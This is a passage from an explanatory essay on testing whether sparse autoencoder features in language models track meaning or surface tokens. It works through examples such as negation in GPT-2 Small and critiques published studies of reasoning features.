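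This removes the crudest lexical features but leaves the broader ones. A feature that activates on any word on the list, whether or not the model is reasoning, could still get a high score. Activating on reasoning that uses none of the ten words lowers a feature's score, because that text falls in $D_{\neg R}$. ReasonScore therefore selects features by vocabulary and doesn't establish whether they track reasoning.

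Galichin and colleagues give several arguments that features with high scores reflect reasoning. They expect the words used in the score to mark moments when the model hesitates, considers alternatives or checks its work, which fits research on how people talk while they think. They read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to show uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They also amplified some of these features while the model solved problems. Of the ten they tested in full, amplifying seven consistently improved performance, and amplifying one raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%.

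The gains are less impressive than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the largest gain is four problems. The researchers chose nine of the ten features because they were the best of the 46 on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. They then reported improvements on MATH-500, the same data they had used to choose those features.

Galichin and colleagues' best evidence compares SAEs from different stages of training. None of the 46 features appeared in an SAE for the base model on general text, and only 4% appeared when the base model was given reasoning text. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, the share was 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training. If the features only detected particular words, one would expect more of them to appear when the base model was given those words. The result suggests that reasoning training changed how the model represents these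 passages, but it doesn't settle whether the features track reasoning or the reasoning model's new tendency to write "wait". Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their vocabulary may not capture all reasoning patterns.

### Proposing candidates

A contrast score is still a good way to choose which features to study. The top 100 of 24,576 features, or 0.4%, are few enough to test individually. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses contrast scores this way in its hypothesis generation phase. It keeps the 16 to 256 features with the largest standardised differences between two classes of text, then ranks them with a classifier.

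A low score can be more informative than a high one. A feature for negation in general should be active on most negated sentences and inactive on most plain ones, so a low AUC on a varied collection is strong evidence against that label. A high AUC is much weaker evidence for it, since a feature for the token " not" could score just as well. The search can also miss negation if an SAE divides it among separate features for "never", "nobody" and "failed to", because each may score poorly on the whole collection.

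The ranking also doesn't show which candidates matter most to the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that correlations, differences in means and similar scores don't in general determine the effect of changing a feature. In one of its examples, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

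## How can matched texts separate meaning from form?

Matched texts can show whether a feature responds to denial or to the word "not". Comparing negated sentences with plain ones can't show this, because denial and "not" nearly always occur together. The researcher therefore adds sentences that deny an event without using "not" and sentences that contain "not" without denying the event, and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

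### Crossing the meaning with the cue

The simplest version is a two-by-two design in which the meaning (she did not open the door) and the cue (the word "not") are each either present or absent. The activations below are invented, and each is the feature's highest value in its sentence.

| | "not" present | "not" absent |
|---|---|---|
| Denies the opening | She did not open the door: 8 | She failed to open the door: 1 |
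| Doesn't deny it | Not only did she open the door: 7 | She opened the door: 0 |

The usual contrast compares the first sentence with the last and gives 8. The crossed design gives two numbers instead. Let $a_{mc}$ be the activation, where $m$ is 1 if the meaning is present and $c$ is 1 if the cue is present. Then

$$E_{\text{cue}} = \tfrac12\big[(a_{11}-a_{10}) + (a_{01}-a_{00})\big], \qquad E_{\text{meaning}} = \tfrac12\big[(a_{11}-a_{01}) + (a_{10}-a_{00})\big]$$

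The cue effect is 7 and the meaning effect is 1. The two effects necessarily add up to the usual contrast, so a contrast of 8 is compatible with any split between them.

The averages can still mislead if the cue-only sentence contains the wrong cue. All three invented features in the next table have a usual contrast of 8.

| Feature responds to | did not open | failed to open | Not only did she open | opened | Cue effect | Meaning effect |
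|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly "not" | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| denial | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| the pair "did not" | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last feature looks half semantic, although it only detects a pair of tokens. "Not only did she open the door" contains both words but not in that order, so the feature is silent there. If "She did not only open the door" replaced that sentence, the feature would reach 8 on it, and the effects would become 8 for the cue and 0 for the meaning. Each suspected cue needs a cue-only sentence of its own. ("Not only did she" has another flaw. The capitalised "Not" is a different token from " not", and it is in the peculiar first position.)

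The design can also misclassify a real negation feature. "She did not only open the door" and "She did not open the door" begin with the same three tokens. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at " not" and every feature's activation there are identical in both sentences. A feature that tracks denial and becomes active at " not" would be just as active in the cue-only sentence, and taking the maximum would make it look lexical. One solution is to read the activation at a later token, such as " door", after the model has processed "only". Another is to put the disambiguating word first, as in "Why not open the door?"

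Unequal effects across the rows of the table can also come from the SAE's threshold. Suppose the cue and the meaning each add 7 to a feature's value before ReLU, and the bias subtracts 6. The value is 8 with both, 1 with either alone and −6 with neither, so the two contributions add. After ReLU the −6 becomes 0, and the feature appears to depend on the cue and the meaning occurring together. Looking at the values before ReLU would prevent this mistake.

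One set of four sentences is weak evidence, since a feature might respond to doors. The researcher would write many sets with different verbs and subjects, compute both effects within each set, and average each effect across the sets. Anything that all four sentences in a set share cancels out.

### The same content in different wordings

The GPT-2 Small series that compared "2 + 2" with "two plus two" varied the wording and kept the content roughly fixed. Its third part, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, reuses the second part's 241 matched sets (688 texts) and runs them through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B, which is about 70 times as large. The sets span seven categories, and most have three wordings, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight".

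For each type of wording, the author took the five features with the highest specialist scores. Other wordings of the same topic didn't count against a feature, so one that responded to arithmetic in any form would have lost nothing by it. The author then compared the lists $A$ and $B$ for two wordings using Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of five features score 1/9, or 0.11, if they share one feature and 0.25 if they share two. The mean score over 19 pairs of wordings was 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma. Six of the pairs in GPT-2 Small and seven in Gemma shared no specialists. The author concludes that specialists in both models mainly detect surface form.

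That is probably right for these texts, though the measure is strict, because a feature that ranks first for one wording and sixth for another counts as not shared. The overlap is also well above chance, since two random lists of five from 24,576 features would share about 0.001 features on average. But the shared features don't necessarily track meaning. In the second part of the series, the symbolic form of simple arithmetic had one top specialist, and the two forms written in words shared a different one. "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight" both contain "three" and "eight", so a feature for number words would produce this result.

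The author also compared texts on all their features at once and got a different result. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarity was 0.503 for texts on the same topic in different wordings and 0.137 for texts on different topics. In Gemma, the figures were 0.825 and 0.695. These come from the write-up's summary table, while its text gives 0.53 and 0.14 for GPT-2 Small and 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma. Texts on the same topic are more similar in both sets of figures, and in a permutation test the topic effect was far larger than chance would produce. The author also used the silhouette score, which measures how much closer a text is to its own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by topic scored higher than grouping by form, but only by 0.042 in GPT-2 Small and 0.080 in Gemma.

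The author proposes that the models have two tiers, with a few selective features detecting form and the wider pattern of activity representing meaning. If so, GPT-2 Small could represent negation across many features without any single feature for it. But the evidence for the second tier concerns topics, which are much coarser than meanings. For example, "8-3" and "5x3" share a topic but have different meanings. Shared vocabulary could also produce the clusters. "I think the meeting went pretty well today" and "She thinks the meeting went pretty well today" have most of their tokens in common, so their patterns of activity would look similar even if every feature were lexical.

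The sets can't settle this because they don't cross form with topic. Symbolic notation appears only in the mathematics texts and emoji only in the social media texts, so there is no good way to hold form fixed while the topic changes. Some sets also change the meaning. "I'm planning a trip to Japan" becomes "He's planning a trip to Japan", and "According to Article 12, Section 3 of the law" becomes "Based on what the law says". The sets mix very different kinds of form, including mathematical notation, formality and a change of language, and none tests negation. A language model helped write the texts, and the single author reports moderate confidence in the methods. The low overlap is reasonable evidence that notation matters a great deal to the most selective features. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary rewording, such as "failed to" for "did not".

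The third part also removed each specialist and looked for changes in the model's output. For GPT-2 Small, the author counted an effect in 4 of 12 conditions on mathematics and 3 of 32 on other text. For Gemma, the counts were 2 of 12 and 4 of 32. The top next token changed on around 0% of prompts for formal English, but on about 58% for German in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small and 91% for Spanish in layer 37 of Gemma. Those last two effects are large, but removing a feature for a few common German words could have much the same result as removing a feature for German. The mathematics results for GPT-2 Small are hard to interpret because the model can't do the sums. In the second part, it continued "2+2" with more copies of "+2".

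*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses matched texts to separate meaning from form in whole representations. It pairs each sentence with a paraphrase and with "twins" that have the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning. A similar match for "She did not open the door" is "She did eventually open the door". Both sentences have the same number of tokens, the same supporting "did" and the same bare verb, and " open the door" is in the same place. The sentence with "eventually" would make a better fourth cell than "She opened the door", which differs from the negated sentence in all of these respects.

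### Removing one form at a time

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a more systematic collection, built for Llama 3.1 8B, a model far larger than GPT-2 Small. It covers 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, with 50 pairs of sentences for each. The first sentence in a pair contains the phenomenon, and the second, called a counterfactual, is a minimal edit that removes it and is supposed to preserve the meaning. For example, "My grandmother was a nurse" becomes "My grandmother worked as a nurse", which removes the verb "be" as a link between subject and description.

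For each feature, they calculate two probabilities from the pairs. Let $Z^{(1)}$ be 1 if the feature is on for the original sentence and $Z^{(0)}$ be 1 if it is on for the counterfactual.

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Z^{(1)}=1 \mid Z^{(0)}=0\big), \qquad \mathrm{PN} = P\big(Z^{(0)}=0 \mid Z^{(1)}=1\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) measures how often adding the phenomenon turns the feature on, and the probability of necessity (PN) measures how often removing the phenomenon turns the feature off. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

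Suppose that, across 50 pairs, a feature is on for only the original sentence in 40, for both sentences in 2 and for neither in 8. PS is 40/48, or 0.83, PN is 40/42, or 0.95, and the overall score is 0.89. A feature counts as "on" when its activation is at or above its median on the corpus. For a sparse feature, that median could easily be zero, and the feature would then count as on for every sentence, so the threshold is worth checking before reusing the measure.

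The features that Jing and colleagues selected had average overall scores between 0.75 and 0.82 for the four kinds of English phenomena (word structure, sentence structure, meaning and use in context). These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same pairs to choose the features and to score them.

A high score on such a pair is evidence that a feature responds to form, since the meaning is meant to stay the same. Suppose the pairs were like "She did not open the door" and "She failed to open the door". A feature for " not" would always be on for the first sentence and off for the second, so it would score 1. A feature for denial would be on for both, so its PN would be 0 and a ranking by overall score would discard it. To find semantic features with these pairs, one would look for features that stay on after the edit, then check that they turn off when the meaning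 changes.

The collection also includes phenomena that are part of a sentence's meaning, such as reference to the future. These are a problem for the design, because an edit can't remove the future reference from a sentence without changing its meaning. The guidelines for writing the pairs are more realistic and ask for the smallest possible difference in meaning. The resulting pairs are still more closely matched than unrelated texts. Some edits also break the grammar. One counterfactual reads "He was able to stable the situation", so a feature that responds to ill-formed English could distinguish the two sentences. The English list includes negative prefixes, as in "unhappy", but not sentences negated with "not".

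Jing and colleagues tested three features against look-alikes. A past-tense feature was active on 80 of 80 past-tense sentences, a feature for adversative sentences (those that contrast two things) on 76 of 80, and a feature for intransitive verbs on 74 of 80. Each feature had four control groups of 80 sentences, such as sentences with "-ing" words for the past-tense feature and causal sentences for the adversative feature. None of the three features was active on any control sentence.

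This result rules out features for suffixes or connecting words in general, but not a feature for one connecting word. If most of the adversative sentences used "but", a feature for "but" would do equally well and would also ignore "because". The missing control is text that uses "but" without the adversative meaning, as in "everyone but her". The intransitive feature is harder to explain this way, because no single word marks a verb as intransitive.

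The Chinese half of the collection allows a stronger comparison because English and Chinese sentences share very few tokens, so a feature for one English word couldn't represent both. For 24 phenomena found in both languages, Jing and colleagues measured how many of the English features also represented the Chinese version. The overlap was greater for meaning and use in context than for word and sentence structure. Translation is a much less useful test for GPT-2 Small, which was trained almost entirely on English text.

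Changing the selected features had less effect than one might expect from their scores. Jing and colleagues set features to 10 to amplify them or to 0 to remove them during generation, and GPT-4o judged the output over 50 trials per phenomenon. Amplifying politeness features made the text more polite in 60% of trials, compared with 32% for random features. Removing past-tense features reduced the past tense in 48% of trials, compared with 44% for random ones. Jing and colleagues suspect that several features jointly control each phenomenon.

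### One word in two senses

Words with several meanings allow the opposite design, in which the word stays the same and its meaning changes. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word, always one that is a single token in GPT-2 Small. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as with "space" in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half its meaning differs, as when a sentence about astronauts in outer space is paired with the one about teeth.

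Minegishi and colleagues put each sentence into a fixed prompt and recorded which SAE feature was most active on the target word. This works only if the word comes after the text that determines its meaning. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs in which both sentences have the same top feature. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs in which the top features differ. Most of the experiments used SAEs they trained themselves, but they also tested public ones.

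| Public SAE | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Specificity is hard to interpret without recall. An SAE that picked its top feature at random would have a specificity of nearly 1 and a recall of nearly 0, for an accuracy of 0.5. An SAE with the same top feature on every text would also have an accuracy of 0.5. It is more informative to compare how often the top feature changes in each half of the data. In GPT-2 Small, it changes in 6% of same-meaning pairs and 38% of different-meaning pairs. The word's sense clearly affects the top feature, but the feature stays the same in 62% of different-meaning pairs.

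For Pythia-70M, the top feature changes in 28% of same-meaning pairs and 32% of different-meaning pairs. With 556 pairs of each kind, this four-point gap could easily be chance. The results don't establish that GPT-2 Small separates senses and Pythia doesn't, because the Pythia SAE was trained on the output of the attention mechanism and the GPT-2 SAE on the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues found that this choice affects the scores even within one layer of one model.

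In GPT-2 Small, specificity improved from about the sixth layer onwards. It was also higher for SAEs trained on attention output than for those trained on the residual stream. Both results are plausible, since a token's sense depends on the surrounding words, which attention has to bring in.

Surface form can explain even a change of top feature. The pairs fix only the target word, and each sense tends to occur with its own neighbours, such as "outer" before "space", so a feature that responds to the phrase "outer space" would count as a success. The same-meaning pairs control for changes of neighbours in general, but not for neighbours that regularly accompany one sense.

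Minegishi and colleagues also looked at the next tokens that the top features promote, and take these lists as evidence that the features correspond to word meanings. For "space" the lists fit fairly well, with "shuttle" and "gravity" for one sense and "occupied" and "vacated" for the other. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the leading tokens are "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". The token "park", further down the list, likewise completes "ballpark", though they cite it as a sign of the social event. This looks like a feature for the token "ball", much like the layer 10 "negation" feature that promotes the endings of "notorious" and "notepad".

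The test is also limited because the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. If a feature for the token is the most active in every sentence, the test records a failure even when a weaker feature distinguishes the senses correctly. Someone studying a particular negation feature can avoid this problem by tracking only that feature, whatever its rank.

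### What a rewording also changes

Rewording a sentence always changes more than its form. Each sentence below means, or nearly means, that the door was not opened, but none uses the word "not".

| Instead of "She did not open the door." | What else changes |
|---|---|
| She failed to open the door. | Implies that she tried; sounds more negative |
| She refused to open the door. | Adds a decision on her part |
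| She never opened the door. | Covers a longer period; one token shorter; "opened" replaces "open" |
| Nobody opened the door. | Denies it of everyone; puts the negative word in first position |
| The door stayed shut. | Leaves her out; describes a state |

Some of these differences are easy to control: neutral text before the sentence moves it out of the first position, and prefixes of different lengths can equalise the token counts. Others need a matched affirmative sentence. In the invented example, the feature had a small meaning effect because its activation was 1 on "She failed to open the door" and 0 on "She opened the door". "She managed to open the door" is a closer match for the first sentence because it has the same structure and also implies that she tried. If the activation is 1 there too, the small effect comes from something the two sentences share, such as "to open", rather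 than from negation.

Frequency is harder to control for. "Did not" is far more common in English than "refused to", and a small model may represent the more common wording better. A feature could therefore respond weakly to an unusual wording because the model fails to represent the negation. "Managed to" also helps here, because it shows how the feature responds to a less common affirmative wording, but two phrases will rarely be equally common in a model's training text. Tone is also hard to remove, because "failed" is gloomy in almost any sentence. A gloomy affirmative sentence, such as "She broke the door", can show whether tone alone activates the feature.

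A paraphrase that changes as little as possible may keep the surface cue. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) had this problem with Pythia 410M, a larger relative of Pythia-70M. Its semantic test was to find a sentence's paraphrase among 70 sentences that had the same grammatical template and different words. The part of the representation trained to capture meaning did well, but the paper notes that this is not entirely surprising, because paraphrases often share many tokens with the original. A feature for " not" would pass a similar test if "She did not open the door" became "She did not open that door".

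When a rewording keeps more of the original words, it is easier to explain a feature's response to both texts by the words they share. Changing more words adds differences in length, frequency and tone. Using several rewordings reduces the problem because their side effects differ. For example, only "refused to" adds a decision, and only "never" shortens the sentence. A feature that responds strongly to both, but not to their affirmative counterparts, is unlikely to be tracking either side effect.

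A feature that responds to reworded negations could still be a detector for a list of negative words. Averaging over rewordings can hide this, since a feature that reaches 8 on "never" and 0 on everything else would have a fairly high mean. It is better to report each wording separately and to include some with no obviously negative word. "The door stayed shut" is a demanding test, which a feature could reasonably fail while still representing grammatical negation. If a feature activates on that sentence but not on "The door stayed open", it is much harder to explain by any short list of words.

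## What do inserted tokens and rewordings reveal?

If the tokens that most strongly activate a feature also activate it when inserted into unrelated text, the feature probably responds to the tokens and not to a meaning. The evidence is stronger if the feature also stops activating when a rewording removes those tokens but keeps the meaning. Ma and colleagues used both methods on candidate reasoning features and found that none qualified as a real reasoning feature. Their models have 2 to 12 billion parameters, so their numerical results apply to small models only by analogy, but the method can be used on small models too.

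In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein extracted features from a small model, Pythia-70M, while it worked on school mathematics problems with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They call some of these "CoT-reasoning features" (CoT is short for "chain of thought"). Step-by-step text has its own stock phrases, so these features could be tracking the phrases rather than the reasoning.

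### Inserting a feature's favourite tokens

The main experiments covered three layers each of Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, and one layer of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from two datasets, one of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and one of step-by-step answers to general questions. Pairing each dataset with each of the seven layers gave 14 configurations. In each one, they compared 1,000 reasoning passages with 1,000 passages of ordinary text and kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$.

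They then averaged each feature's activation over every occurrence of each token in the reasoning text and ranked the tokens. They did the same for pairs and triples of tokens.

Next, they took ordinary passages of 64 tokens, left 500 unaltered and inserted highly ranked tokens into another 500. They used eight methods of insertion. Four used three of the feature's top ten tokens, placing them at the start of the passage, throughout it, in place of random words, or in a comma-separated list. Other methods inserted two pairs or one triple of tokens, or a token together with the tokens that often precede it.

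For each method, they calculated Cohen's $d$ between the altered and unaltered passages, and they classified the feature by its largest result.

| Class | Cohen's $d$ | Chance that an altered passage scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | below 56% |

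The last column converts $d$ to an AUC, written as a percentage. The conversion assumes bell curves of equal width, which SAE activations don't follow, so the percentages are only a guide. They do show that a feature can count as "weakly token-driven" with an AUC only a little above chance, which is 50%.

### How many features responded

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven, depending on the configuration. (A preprint from January 2026 reported 59% to 94%.) Without the weak class, the range drops to between 29% and 75%.

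That range covers only the 14 main configurations. Ma and colleagues also tested one layer in each of three other models, where the results varied more.

| Model and reasoning text | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general questions | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
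| Gemma 2 9B, general questions | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B, general questions | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

For Gemma 2 2B on general questions, 43% of the candidates responded, but only 1% responded strongly. At the other extreme, in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 95% responded when the researchers chose the candidates by AUC and 96% when they chose them by frequency ratio.

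These percentages give no sound basis for estimating how much features in GPT-2 Small would respond. The smallest model tested had the weakest responses, but size doesn't explain the pattern. Gemma 2 9B was almost as unresponsive as Gemma 2 2B, and Gemma 3 4B had larger average effects than Gemma 3 12B in all six comparisons. The SAEs also came from different releases.

Effect sizes also don't say how much of a feature's normal response the tokens reproduce. For that, one can compare the rise caused by insertion with the difference between reasoning text and ordinary text:

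$$r = \frac{\bar a^{\text{inserted}} - \bar a^{\text{ordinary}}}{\bar a^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a^{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Ma and colleagues report the activations needed for this in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, using the best insertion method for each feature.

| Text | Mean over features | Median over features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary, with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
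| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

They conclude that insertion raises the features' activations to the level seen on real reasoning text. The means support this, with $r$ at 94%, but the medians give an $r$ of only 36%. A few features with very large activations dominate the means, so the median is a better guide to a typical feature. The inserted tokens alone don't seem to be enough to bring such a feature to its usual level.

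They also measured how much of each feature's total activation falls on the 30 tokens that activate it most, which gives a different picture of which features are lexical. Features found with the general questions were usually more concentrated on a few tokens than features found with the mathematics. Yet inserting tokens had a smaller average effect on the general-question features in six of the seven layers. Both results can hold if some features are active on a particular token only after certain other words. For example, a feature for " not" after "did" would have all its activation on " not", but inserting " not" alone would not activate it.

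### What a response does and doesn't prove

Using the strongest of eight results makes a token-driven verdict more likely, though mostly for reasons other than chance. With 500 passages on each side, the standard error of a small $d$ is about 0.06. A feature with no real response would therefore exceed 0.2 by chance less than 0.1% of the time for one method, and less than 1% of the time across all eight. Chance should put at most one feature in a hundred in the wrong class.

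A more serious problem is that eight methods give a feature eight ways to respond, and some have little to do with single words. Placing the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of the features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that the presence of the tokens is usually enough to activate a feature. But attention lets every later token draw on the opening words, and the maximum activation doesn't show where in the passage the feature became active. The feature might be responding to text that opens like a worked answer. Recording the position of the maximum would help settle this.

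The unaltered passages are also an imperfect comparison, because nothing was inserted into them. Three stray words make a passage odd, and some features may respond to that oddness. Inserting three arbitrary words of similar frequency would show how much of the effect comes from the disruption alone.

Inserted tokens can also carry meaning. This matters little for reasoning, since scattering "wait" and "therefore" through a recipe doesn't turn it into an argument. If a feature responds strongly to that recipe, this is good evidence that it isn't tracking reasoning alone. The problem is much greater for negation, because inserting " not" before a verb usually denies something, so a feature for denial should respond.

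A feature that doesn't respond to inserted tokens isn't necessarily semantic. The researchers inserted at most a few tokens at a time, so a detector for a longer phrase could easily be classed as context-dependent. Several of the features classed this way turned out to be detectors for longer phrases.

### Texts written to break the label

Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples to the context-dependent features. If a configuration had more than 20 such features, they drew 20 at random. For each feature, they gave Gemini the tokens and phrases most associated with it, along with passages that strongly activated it and the activation on each token. Gemini used these to propose what the feature might be detecting.

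In each round, Gemini wrote five texts that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of activating passages that kept the reasoning but avoided the pattern. The researchers ran all ten through the model under study. Let $M$ be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if its activation exceeded $0.5M$. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation stayed below $0.05M$. The search ended after ten rounds, or earlier if it had produced three false positives and three false negatives.

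These thresholds are demanding. If a feature's highest activation is 100, a text about cooking has to push it above 50, and a paraphrase has to bring it below 5. A paraphrase that only halves the activation doesn't count against the feature.

None of the 248 features passed. In the additional models, none of the 37 features from Llama 3.1 8B or the 40 from each Gemma 2 model passed either.

The top-activating passages for feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B come from answers to simple arithmetic questions. One adds the 2 marbles Olivia finds to the 7 she already has. To test the hypothesis that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to", Gemini wrote a short text that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and describes crumbs and paper towels. According to Gemini's write-up, the feature reached about 677 on text like this, the same as on the arithmetic. It was active on the word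 "I". Gemini then rewrote the marble problem without the phrase, starting from 7 marbles, adding 2 and arriving at 9. This version kept every step of the calculation, but the feature did not activate on it.

Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. Ma and colleagues include deliberate planning in their definition of reasoning, but one text labeled non-reasoning describes someone hiding from guards who works out how to reach and open a ventilation shaft, which looks a lot like planning. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they are meant to keep. One feature is active on text in which a writer plans an answer about the ethics of AI, but one of the paraphrases only states that ethical risks are greatest in data collection. A feature that tracks planning should not activate on that sentence. The researchers reviewed the counterexamples by hand, but a stricter reviewer would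 probably have rejected some of them.

Gemini also gave the final verdict after seeing all the evidence, including its own hypothesis. It reported high confidence for 30 of the 37 Llama features, 34 of the 40 from Gemma 2 9B and 36 of the 40 from Gemma 2 2B. The verdicts would be more trustworthy if they came from a separate judge, especially in the doubtful cases.

### Could any feature pass?

When every candidate fails, the test itself may be impossible to pass. A long enough search is likely to find three failed paraphrases even for a good feature. Suppose a feature stays active on 90% of good paraphrases, which would be impressive. Ten rounds produce 50 paraphrases, and the chance that at least three of them fail to activate the feature is about 89%. If the search also found three false positives, the feature would meet the criteria for a confound, even though the label "reasoning" described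 it quite well.

But the search rarely had to go on that long. In an appendix covering 153 of the features, 75% met the stopping criteria within two rounds. For each of those, at least three of no more than ten paraphrases had brought the activation below 5% of its maximum. If a feature could survive 90% of paraphrases, three or more of ten would break it only about 7% of the time. Gemini's paraphrases targeted each feature's weak spot, so they are not a fair sample of all possible ones. Still, most of these features probably failed because they were fragile, not just because the search was long.

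A better objection to requiring that a feature stay active through every rewording is that an SAE might spread a meaning over several features. Each would then fail the test by itself, though the group as a whole might stay active through nearly any paraphrase. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out reasoning spread over many features, or features that respond jointly to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning. They also limit their conclusions to the models and SAEs they studied, and note that Gemini's search for confounds wasn't exhaustive. Their claim is about whether one feature deserves the label "reasoning", and they present contrast scores as a source of hypotheses that still need testing.

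The candidates also changed with the dataset, and a threshold cannot explain this, however strict it is. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. A feature for general reasoning should appear in both lists. The features that appeared in both and survived insertion detected things like mathematical notation and formal connecting phrases.

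### The steering check

Ma and colleagues also checked whether amplifying the top three features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B improved the model's reasoning. They added each feature's direction to the residual stream at twice its highest activation on reasoning text. They tested the model on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
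|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so a model that scores lower has probably stopped giving usable answers. Steering at twice the maximum activation may have been too strong. Because the experiment used only one steering strength and no random direction for comparison, it provides very little evidence about what the features represent. Ma and colleagues call the experiment supplementary and don't base their conclusions on it.

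### Adapting the procedure to " not" in GPT-2 Small

Suppose a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small has separated negated sentences from plain ones, and " not" is the token that activates it most strongly. The ordinary passages for the insertion test should contain no negation, including "never", "nobody" and contractions such as "don't". Passages of 64 tokens leave enough room for insertions within the 128-token context used to train Joseph Bloom's SAEs. Each passage also needs a neutral opening, or tokens inserted "at the start" will land in the first position, where GPT-2's activations are unusual.

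Choosing where to put " not" is harder. In "The committee not approved the plan", the grammar is wrong but a reader still takes the sentence as a denial, so a feature's response wouldn't distinguish the word from its meaning. The word has to appear where it denies nothing and where the preceding context makes this clear, such as in a list of words.

| Text after a neutral opening | Feature for " not" | Feature for "did not" | Feature for denial |
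|---|---|---|---|
| The card listed the words lamp, not, river. | active | silent | silent |
| The card listed the words lamp, did not, river. | active | active | silent |
| The train did not arrive. | active | active | active |
| The train failed to arrive. | silent | silent | active |
| The card listed the words lamp, also, river. | silent | silent | silent |

The last row controls for the disruption that any inserted word causes. GPT-2 Small may be poor at telling a word in a list from a word in use. If so, even its best feature for denial might respond to the first two rows, and a strong response there would be weaker evidence for a purely lexical feature than the table implies.

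The effect-size classes are unreliable here. Suppose the feature averages 0.2 on ordinary passages and 8 on real negations. If the list with " not" in it raises the average to 7, then $r$ is 87%, and the word alone explains most of the response. If the list raises it to only 1.2, $r$ is 13%, but with a standard deviation of 1 in both sets of passages, $d$ is 1.0. The feature would still count as "token-driven", even though the word has a small effect and the rest of the response comes from context.

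For the counterexamples, a language model would write texts that use " not" without denying an event, such as "Whether or not it rains, the match starts at noon." It would also reword the passages that activate the feature most strongly, so that "He did not reply" might become "He kept silent". If the feature's highest activation on negated text is 12, an activation above 6 on one of the " not" texts or below 0.6 on a rewording would count against the label "negation". Someone who hasn't seen the activations should first decide which texts deny something, because some of Gemini's examples were wrong on this point.

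It would also help to write a fixed number of texts, perhaps 50 of each kind, and report how many succeed. A search that stops after three failures could reject a feature that is active on 45 of 50 rewordings as well as one that is active on only 5.

The procedure should also test a label that ought to pass. Cho and colleagues' single-token features are good candidates, because each responds almost entirely to one known word. For each feature, the language model would try to write texts that contain the word but don't activate the feature, and texts that activate the feature without containing the word. If it easily produces many of both, the thresholds are too strict, and the failure of the label "negation" under the same thresholds would be weak evidence against that label.

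## Do ablation and steering settle what a feature means?

Ablation and steering can show that a model uses a feature, but they don't establish what the feature represents. Inserting tokens or rewording the text shows when a feature is active, while ablation and steering change its activation on the same text to show how it affects the output. Removing either a detector of the token " not" or a feature for denial would change how a model continues a negated sentence, so that change alone doesn't show which of the two was removed.

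### Three ways to change a feature

Let $x$ be the vector at one token, $z_i$ the feature's activation there and $d_i$ its direction. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, $z_i d_i$, from $x$. Steering adds $\alpha d_i$ to $x$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen amount. Activation patching replaces $z_i$ with the feature's activation on another text.

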